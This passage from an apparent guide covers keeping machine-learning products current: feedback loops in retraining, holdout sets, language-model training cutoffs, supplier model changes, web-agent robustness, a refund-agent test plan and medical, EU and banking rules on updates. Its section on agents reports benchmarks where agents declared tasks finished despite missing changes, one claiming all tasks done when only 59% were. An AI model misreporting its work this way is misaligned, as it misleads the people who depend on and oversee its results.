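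No version of test-time adaptation can learn a new P(Y|X) from inputs alone, so the method suits changes in lighting or equipment much better than changes in borrowers' behaviour. A team that uses it should keep a frozen copy of the original model and regularly compare it with the adapted model on a few labelled cases. The team should also monitor the mix of predictions. If the adapted model normally flags 10% of items but now flags 0.2%, while the frozen copy still flags 9%, the adapted model is probably collapsing.

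### Learning from outcomes the product has changed

Retraining can make a useful model worse because people act on its predictions. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would die without extra care. The model flags them, doctors intervene and only 20 die. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. If doctors intervene only when the estimated risk is above 30%, the next 100 such patients will get no extra care, and 40 will die.

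Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, a study from 2023, simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They changed some recorded outcomes as if staff had acted on the model, retrained it, and set each version to catch 90% of deaths. They then measured specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged:

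- A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A new model for deaths lost 8% to 15% if the hospital was already using a model to prevent kidney injury, which often precedes death.
- When the hospital used both models at once, acting on one reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The 39% figure corresponds to a fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives for the case where the model's correct warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths they predicted. But the average loss over all the retrainings was only 20% in that case, and it rose only to 31% when the warnings prevented 50%. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe then died of neglect. Such deaths are hard to predict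 and may account for much of the loss at the 5% level. Neither recording which patients had received an intervention nor leaving those patients out of the training data fully solved the problem.

Recalibration is a smaller change, but it can still reinforce a self-fulfilling prophecy like the one in the radiotherapy example. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies a lung-support machine to a group of transplant patients because the model gives them only a 9% chance of survival. The patients die, and the updated model gives the group a 0% chance. Better machines might later save some similar patients, but the hospital would never find out because it would no longer use the machines for them.

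A team may also retrain a model that didn't need it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed while doctors increasingly acted on its alerts. When the share of patients receiving treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that seemed correct was about 65% below its true value. They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding these back:

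true share of correct alerts = observed share + outcomes prevented / number of alerts

In the example above, that is 20/100 + 20/100 = 40%, the original risk. The correction worked well in the simulations, but it needs a good estimate of how effective the treatment is, and it assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

### Forgetting rare cases and disrupting users

A short training window can leave out rare conditions. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a window of 630 patients has a 53% chance of containing no case of it (0.999⁶³⁰ ≈ 0.53). A neural network that continues training on new data can also lose what it learned from old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists this and the question of when to retrain among the problems that need more study.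 A simple precaution is to keep a permanent collection of rare but important cases and include it in every training set and test.

An updated model should be tested separately on the old population. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that updates an imaging model with data from another hospital's new scanners. The new model must not do worse on patients scanned with the old scanners, so the team should compare the old and new models on those patients.

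An update can make a model more accurate overall and still create new errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. If accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, anywhere from zero to 6% of cases could be negative flips, so up to 600 of 10,000 users could find that something that used to work no longer does. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) notes that negative flips can be common even between two networks that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. It also describes evidence that such errors can hurt how well a person and a model perform together, presumably because people have learned when to trust the old version.

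Teams can reduce these flips. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) averaged the parameters of the old and new models and reduced negative flips without losing the gain in accuracy (*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*). Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) suggest checking where equally good models disagree to estimate in advance which predictions are likely to change (*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*).

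Adding a new input can harm the people who lack it. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an emergency department that adds laboratory results to a model of which patients will need admission. Three hours after arrival, some patients have no results yet. The department reviews the 20% of visits with the highest scores. They compared this update with ordinary retraining on the old inputs, using records from two hospitals:

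| Admitted patients without laboratory results who made the list | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary retraining | 18.8% | 22.6% |
| After adding laboratory results | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The list caught more admitted patients overall, so a hospital that checked only the total would have approved the update. Calibration among untested patients even improved. Untested patients are less ill on average, so it is reasonable for them to rank somewhat lower, but those who needed admission became much easier to miss. Siddappa and colleagues used a simple solution, reserving for untested patients the share of places they would have had after ordinary retraining. This reversed most or all of the loss with almost no downside.

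### Safeguards

The most direct protection against learning from altered outcomes is an untreated comparison group, or holdout set. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose choosing some patients at random, giving them normal care without a score, and training the next model only on them. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women with high scores take aspirin and so have fewer complications, which would make their risk factors look harmless in a retrained model. Training on women who had a score but took no aspirin wouldn't solve this, because the score influenced which women went without aspirin.

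The group shouldn't be too small or too large. Suppose 100,000 patients are eligible, going without a score costs an average of $100 per patient, and a model trained on n patients makes errors that cost each of the others $20,000/n. The total is about

100n + 100,000 × 20,000/n

which is lowest when n is about 4,500, at roughly $0.9 million. With 1,000 patients or 20,000, it would be about $2.1 million.

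Withholding a score is ethically uncomfortable, and Ansari and colleagues worry that it puts patients at risk once the score has become part of standard care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives can be worse, because an inaccurate score affects every patient. Their argument seems strongest when the score makes a modest difference to each patient and the population is large. Where going without the score could be fatal, estimating the treatment's effect is probably better, even though it requires more assumptions. A lender has an easier choice, since it can use the random sample suggested earlier, drawn from applicants it would normally refuse.

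Before an update takes effect, the team can run the new model in shadow mode, recording its predictions without acting on them. The cases where it disagrees with the old model are the most informative. If the models disagree on 100 of 2,000 cases, and the new one is right on 65 of those and the old one on 35, the difference is three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reviewing the 35 cases the new model got wrong may also reveal a group that it handles badly. But a shadow run can't show how people will respond to the new predictions, so it makes sense to introduce the model to a small share of users first.

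The team also needs a way to roll back, and should decide beforehand what would trigger it. Restoring the old model file isn't enough if the thresholds, input definitions or surrounding software have changed, so the team should save all of these together and practise switching back. It should also record which decisions each version influenced, as Vaid and colleagues recommend for hospitals. Rolling back doesn't remove the bad version's effects from the outcome data, and without that record the next model will be trained on them.

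## Keeping products built on language models current

A team can roll back a model only if it controls that model. Many teams instead pay to use a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, that runs on the supplier's servers. Their products send it text through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The team writes the instructions and connects the model to documents and tools, but the supplier chose the training data, decided when to stop collecting them and can change how the model runs. The team therefore can't compare the training data with current data or refit the model to last month's outcomes.

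Building a product on a language model adds three regularities to the team's list. Facts in the training data must still be true, the supplier must keep serving the same model, and the websites and tools the model uses must keep working the same way.

### Facts after the training cutoff

Suppliers usually publish a training cutoff, the date of the newest text they say a model learned from. The effective cutoff, after which the model's answers about new events get much worse, can be earlier than the stated one. Web collections contain many old copies of pages, and people go on writing about an event for years, so there may be little text about the last months before the stated date. The effective cutoff can also be a few months later than the stated one, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats only the release date as a firm upper limit on how recent a model's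 knowledge can be.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score dropped:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
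| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its training cutoff is no substitute for measuring what it knows. Grok-4's self-reported cutoff was November 2023, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. The lower score for the middle period may reflect a partial update to its training data, or just a greater tendency to decline questions, since the model declined 47% of those questions compared with 29% of the earlier ones. Either way, a user would get fewer right answers about 2024 than the stated cutoff suggests.

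The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, divided equally between economic policy, industries, market movements and individual assets. They fit each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that stays high, declines, then stays low, and take the first month at the low level as the cutoff. They report that its timing differs between types of financial information. They want the cutoff mainly for backtests, which are compromised if the model was trained on what happened next. If a model has learned a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70% implies that it has learned only 60% of them.

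### Why a model may misjudge the date

A language model has no clock, and its training data suggest that the present is around when the data end. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) prompted models with phrases such as "In 2021 there", varying the year, and checked whether the most likely next verb was in the past tense. For 13 openly available models, the year at which the verb switched from past to future tense was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff.

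Putting today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that the product sends before the conversation, is only a partial remedy, because a model can state the right date and still write as if it were earlier. In the same study, adding the date changed the year that models stated in 94.6% of tests, but the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%.

Larger commercial models can also fail to use facts they have learned. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. When the question mentioned the reorganisation, at least 20 models named the new province at least half the time. When it didn't, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month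 to the question brought six models to 100%.

The models' answers depended on where the date appeared. When models answered without intermediate reasoning and today's date was in the system prompt, 10 of 12 still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen ran these comparisons after seeing their main results, so the exact figures need confirming. Some models may also have given the old province because they took the question literally when it named an abolished district. When the question used a ward's new name, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old one for 82% of the names that had existed before the reform.

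Adding a date to a prompt can also make a model less accurate on questions whose answers haven't changed. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to put communes that had kept their province into a neighbouring one, and their accuracy on these communes fell by 18 to 21 points. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that some dates in the system prompt lowered two Llama models' scores by at least 10 points on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. In those cases, 11–52% of their answers contained a refusal or questioned the date. The other model families in the study had no significant loss. A team that adds a date should therefore also test questions whose answers have stayed the same.

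### How far retrieval helps

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents, or the web, and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. It can work very well for language models, but a credit-scoring model can't take in a new rule as text. Phan and Nguyen tested seven small language models that had no information about the Vietnamese reform. When given a passage written after the reform, the models answered 71–98% of questions correctly.

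The results were worse when the collection also contained old passages, as most companies' collections do. These are the shares of answers that were out of date:

| Passages in the prompt | Seven small models unaware of the reform | Five models that knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| New only | 2–19% | 0–0.8% |
| Old and new, from the same kind of source | 14–30% | 0–5% |
| New from Wikipedia, old from a short standard text | 32–62% | 1–16% |

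The last row covers a different set of questions, and the five models also differed from the others in size or supplier, so something other than their knowledge of the reform may have protected them. Labelling each passage with its date helped the small models by at most 4 points. Removing old documents is safer than labelling them and relying on the model to choose correctly.

A model may answer from its stored knowledge even when it is given a single, correct passage. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse when a passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge, except on tasks that required no knowledge. Estimates of how often models keep the stored answer vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment, in which models kept the stored answer 47% of the time, with one from 2024, in which they followed the passage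 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, since the earlier experiment only swapped names in existing passages, while the later one used fluent, coherent text. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory most for well-known facts. They may therefore be more likely to ignore a passage about a recent rule change when the rule is famous than when it is obscure.

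A model that trusted every passage would accept false ones. *Three Regimes* also cites a study in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge.

Retrieval also doesn't help if the model doesn't search. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. It relied on outdated American standards and expressed no doubt, although the level matched a limit that the EU had set in February 2024. Such a question contains no hint that the answer may have changed. When Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool for looking up the date, five never used it. A product that depends on current facts should search every time instead of letting the model decide whether to.

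### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace a model, retire it, train it further, compress it to save money, or change its instructions. In "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Those models are obsolete, but such changes still happen.

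Some changes in a model's behaviour are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude. On 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how servers shared the work raised that figure to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third could make the system drop the most likely next word. Users had complained since early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The last routing repairs reached customers on 18 September.

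In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced new complaints to three changes in its products. Claude Code, its programming tool, had started to reason less by default. A bug made it discard its earlier reasoning on every turn after an idle session resumed. A new instruction limited the text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of testing found no problem with that instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. The API was unaffected, so a company running its own software on it would have noticed nothing, but one using Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, could have been affected. When quality drops, a team's own prompt edits are also worth checking as a possible cause.

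The standard protection is version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the newest. This prevents planned replacements from arriving unannounced, but the software and hardware that run the model can still change. The programmer Simon Willison reported that an upgrade to that software made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025, even though the version number hadn't changed. Suppliers also retire old versions eventually, and a pinned model's knowledge keeps getting older, so pinning mainly gives the team time to test the next version.

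The team also needs a regression test, a fixed set of requests that it reruns regularly and compares with earlier results. The test's main weakness is that small faults are hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose a product normally passes 95% of its test requests, and misrouting causes half of the affected requests that would have passed to fail. If misrouting affects 16% of requests, the pass rate falls to 87.4%, and about 70 requests would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it affects 0.8%, the pass rate falls only to 94.6%, and the team would need about 21,000 requests. Both estimates assume that requests are independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, and a test could easily have missed the faulty servers.

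More sensitive methods compare the outputs themselves. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to samples of a model's text from different dates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of the probabilities that models gave to a single word or part of a word. Over more than four months, these checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one supplier's service for one model). Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be the most stable. Two suppliers declined to give details. Neither method shows whether a change made the answers worse, so the team should rerun its regression test after an alarm.

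### When websites and tools change

An agent is a language model that acts as well as writes, by clicking through web pages or calling other software. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, from the style of the early web to modern designs, and set the same 231 goals on every version. These are the success rates of one small model, Qwen-3 4B, which read the pages as text:

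| Training on the sites | Version 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest version improved results by one point on that version but worsened them by nine on the modern one. Training on five versions improved results on all five and on the sixth, which the model hadn't seen. Differences between versions affected agents more when they worked from images. Another small model's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the versions when it used screenshots with labelled buttons, but only from 20.4% to 27.8% when it read the page's code. All these agents were poor to begin with compared with people, who completed about 97% of the tasks.

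Stronger agents also struggle when a site malfunctions. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal site and once on a copy altered to include a problem such as a hidden button, a temporary error or a false "Saved" message. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 72.1% to 44.5%, and GPT-5.4's from 61.3% to 35.1%. Success rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points across six agents, compared with 10.0 for people on their first attempt at a sample of 140 tasks. In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing.

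*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents with pop-ups, delays and confusing labels, and their success rates fell by 13.8% to 78.6% relative to the original rates. Six of the seven used GPT-5.5, so much of the variation probably came from the tasks and the software around the model. Both studies used disturbances chosen to cause trouble, so neither estimates the effect of an ordinary redesign.

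The most dangerous changes may produce no error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from software that lets agents use GitHub, a site for storing code. If an agent asks for a new repository without specifying who can see it, version 1.4.0 of the software makes it private, but version 1.3.0 makes it public. An operator who rolls back to the older version could publish confidential code. A request that specified a private repository worked the same way in both versions. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

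### What general models handle without retraining

Changes to software can also help the models that use it. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave two models the same 255 tasks on four releases of six desktop programs, with up to three attempts at each. Both models did better on the newest release of every program than on the oldest. On QGIS, a mapping program, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%. The newer releases had clearer descriptions and single commands for jobs that used to take many steps. A narrow model that had learned the old sequence of commands would have gained nothing from these improvements until someone retrained it.

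Broad training also seems to help with interruptions. *D-GARA* (2025) found that large general models handled them better than models trained specifically to operate screens. GPT-4o's success rate, for example, fell from 69% to 61%. In *SCAFFOLD* (2026), shuffling the hidden labels in a page's code lowered three agents' scores by about 2 to 4 points. In *TimeWarp*, the score of the model with no training on the sites varied by less than five points between the oldest and newest designs.

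This evidence suggests that general models often cope when they can see a new arrangement and read about it. They do much worse when a page falsely reports success, a default changes silently or an old document contradicts a new one. A robust agent therefore needs software that independently checks its results. In Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues' *WebPageBench* (2026), one agent reported finishing every task, but it had finished only 59% according to the sites' own logs.

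The tests also go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026) reviewed 100 tasks on live websites and found that the reference answers to 13 were outdated or used a different definition. Deleting problematic tasks is risky. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that one team excluded 55 tasks from another test as impossible, though many were only difficult.

### A test plan for a new refund policy

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent answers questions about returns and pays refunds through a payment tool. Customers have had 30 days from delivery to return unwanted goods. For orders placed from 1 April, they will have 14 days. They can still return faulty goods for a year.

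1. Find every copy of the old policy, including help pages, sample replies and the agent's instructions. Replace them with one document that states which orders each rule covers.
2. Have ordinary code calculate each deadline from the order and delivery dates and pass the result to the agent, so the model doesn't have to know the date or choose between policies.
3. Write test conversations and work out the correct outcomes by hand. For a test date of 25 April, they might include:

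| Ordered | Delivered | Situation | Correct outcome | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March | 2 April | Unwanted | Refund | The new rule is affecting old orders |
| 2 April | 5 April | Unwanted | No refund | The agent still uses the old rule |
| 10 April | 15 April | Unwanted | Refund | The agent has become too strict |
| 2 April | 5 April | Faulty | Refund | The change has spread to another rule |
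| 10 April | 15 April | Unwanted, but the tool reports a payment it didn't make | Pass to staff | The agent doesn't check payments |

4. Run 60 differently worded conversations of each type on a pinned model, and judge them by the payment records, not by the agent's closing message.
5. Put the old help page back and repeat the test. If the agent now fails, a single forgotten copy could cause the same failure in use.
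6. Release the agent to 5% of customers, with staff checking every refusal, and rerun the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the payment tool changes.

If all 60 conversations of one type pass, the shop can be 95% confident only that the error rate for that type is below about 5% (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). With 2,000 such requests a month, that could be up to 100 mistakes. The shop should run about 300 conversations of the first type, where a mistake denies customers money they are owed, to lower the limit to 1%. Once the last 30-day deadline has passed, it should delete the old rule from the document and retire the test cases that depend on it.

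## Approving updates and assigning responsibility

The shop can release its new refund agent as soon as it is happy with the tests, but the maker of a hospital alert often needs a regulator's permission. The regulator approves one version of a product based on test results for that version. Forbidding unapproved changes prevents the release of updates that lack such results. However, the original results become less relevant as patients, equipment and treatments change, so an alert that nobody may alter can become dangerous while it is still legal to use.

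### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. It can instead describe planned changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

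FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same parts in the new version. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law.

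A plan can cover retraining to improve performance, new sources of the same input (such as another make of scanner), and some changes for particular groups of patients. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. FDA recommends that the plan list a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan also has to state how often updates will happen, whether they will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

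The FDA suggests setting limits in advance for automatic updates. For example, a plan could let software recalibrate a model by moving its intercept up or down by at most 0.5. A predicted risk of 10% could then become anything from 6.3% to 15.5%.

The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer must keep the test data away from the developers and compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. The comparison with the original keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed. If each version only had to be within 3 percentage points of the one before, ten updates could reduce the share of emergencies an alert detects from 90% to 60%. When an update fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update. It can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

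In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect would be.

A plan permits updates but doesn't require them. A manufacturer that never makes the planned changes has not departed from its plan, even if the old version is getting worse. FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices, but much of the detail in the guidance takes the form of questions, such as whether the manufacturer has a plan for monitoring performance in use and criteria for rolling back an update.

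On 30 September 2025, FDA asked for public comment on monitoring, including "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift", with replies due by 1 December (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request covers some of the same difficulties as NIST's later survey of monitoring. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is for discussion and is not draft or final guidance, so it imposed no new duties. A separate FDA document, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, proposes extending change plans to devices in general, but it was still a draft in May 2026.

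### An allowed and a disallowed change

The 2024 guidance includes a hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen readings suggest the patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original.

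FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 points. The retrained model has significantly fewer false alarms and detects 895 of 1,000 test episodes. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 87.6% to 91.4%, above the 87% minimum, so the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it had detected 179 of 200 episodes, its measured sensitivity would still be 89.5%, but the update would fail because the interval would start at 85.3%.

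If the manufacturer discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it needs a new application because the plan doesn't include this use or a way to test it. Even a planned change will probably need one if the manufacturer can't follow the protocol. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to determine the correct answers by a different method, so it must apply again.

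A fixed pass mark can block a useful update. If patients have changed so much that the original alarm now detects only 80% of episodes, a version that detects 85% would be an improvement, but it would fail a test that requires 87%. The plan should instead require the manufacturer to test both versions on the same recent patients. It should also specify what happens if both do badly, because a new version can be better than a dangerous one and still be unsafe.

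### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes credit scoring, hiring filters and many AI medical devices as high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

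Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan for medical devices, but often nobody outside the company reviews the planned changes, because providers of credit scores and hiring filters can generally carry out the assessment themselves. For example, a lender could document that it will recalibrate its score every quarter within set limits. It might need a new assessment if it later added applicants' phone records as an input without having planned to.

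Article 15 deals with feedback loops. If a system continues to learn in use, its provider must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. Such a rule is useful because a hospital model, for example, can learn to underestimate the risk of patients whom its warnings saved. But Article 15 doesn't prescribe a remedy, such as an untreated comparison group. It also doesn't clearly cover a model that stays fixed between the provider's yearly refits, although the same harm can occur.

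Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. They must collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, throughout a system's lifetime and use it to check that the system still meets the requirements (text reproduced in SpringLex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has changed the timetable. Since it came into force on 27 July 2026, the main dates have been:

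- 2 September 2027: deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans. The original Act had called for a binding template.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, start to apply to listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring.
- 2 August 2028: the same requirements start to apply to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

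The postponement doesn't mention the monitoring duty in Article 72, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats the duty as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The duty may have little force yet, because the requirements providers would check their systems against and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have both been postponed.

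The transition also gives companies a reason not to update. A system already on the market when the high-risk requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that launches a hiring filter in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements if it leaves the design alone. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, so a routine refit might not end the exemption, but a redesign probably would, even if the filter badly needed one.

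### American guidance for banks

American banks generally approve updates to their own credit scores. From 2011, the main advice on doing this was a document called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

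The new guidance keeps the main steps. Before using a model, a bank normally validates it by examining its design and assumptions and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. It then monitors whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. If the model stops working, the bank may recalibrate it, rebuild it or adjust its output by hand. The people who challenge the model need enough expertise to find problems, independence to report them and standing to get them fixed.

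A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. During a wave of layoffs, for example, a bank might use a hastily recalibrated score for small loans only. An FDA change plan doesn't offer this flexibility for events that the manufacturer didn't foresee.

The changes since 2011 mostly loosen the guidance. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas the new document lets the bank decide how often. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Failing to follow it is not in itself grounds for criticism, but supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

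The guidance also excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. Software that only applies the $10,000 cash-reporting rule would be excluded, for example. Banks should still choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones.

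| | US medical devices | EU high-risk AI | US bank models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the product first | FDA | The provider or an outside body, depending on the product | The bank |
| Updates that need no new outside approval | Those that follow an authorised plan | Those the provider planned at the first assessment | Generally all |
| Monitoring in use | FDA expects it, but the details vary | The law requires it, with some doubt about when the duty starts | Regulators recommend it |
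| Main weakness | Unforeseen repairs may have to wait | Older products can stay exempt by not changing | Much depends on the bank's own reviewers |

### Who must act

In all three systems, someone has to notice that a product is getting worse, and often nobody has all the evidence. The supplier of a sepsis alert knows how it trained the model and what it has changed since, but may never learn what happened to the patients. The hospital knows what happened to its own patients but can't inspect the training data. A nurse can see that an alert is wrong for one patient but can't tell whether other hospitals have the same problem.

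Suppose 20 hospitals use the alert, and each normally has an average of five missed cases a month. A faulty update raises the average to seven. Even without the fault, a single hospital would have seven or more missed cases in about one month in four, so it has little reason for alarm. But across all 20 hospitals, the monthly total rises from about 100 to 140, which is four standard deviations above normal. Only someone who receives every hospital's figures can see this, and the supplier is usually in the best position to collect them.

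A hospital can find a local fault more easily than the supplier can. If new laboratory software at one hospital raises its missed cases from five to 15, the hospital should notice at once. The supplier would see the total across all hospitals rise from 100 to 110, which could easily be chance.

Responsibility should follow from what each party can see and do:

- Users, such as nurses and loan officers, should be free to override an output that looks wrong, and should report it.
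- The deployer should check its own inputs and outcomes, pause the product when necessary and inform the supplier.
- The supplier should combine reports from all its customers, warn them about shared faults and test repairs.

Whoever first sees a product causing harm should have the authority to stop it, even if only the supplier can repair it. In Michigan, nurses noticed too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off without waiting for a new model.

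Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one can become its legal provider. A lender that builds a credit score on someone else's AI system could be in this position. The Digital Omnibus requires the original supplier to give such a company technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But the supplier doesn't have to provide these if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so the lender should read the supplier's terms before building.

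The European Union also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers on the information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give, with an exception for some open-source components. The Federal Reserve recommends that banks validate and monitor a vendor's model even if the vendor refuses to reveal its code or data.

### What to put in the contract and the log

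A contract between a supplier and a deployer should settle at least:

- how much notice the supplier gives before changing the model, its inputs or the software that runs it
- how long the old version stays available, and who can order a return to it
- what the supplier reveals about training data, test results and known weaknesses
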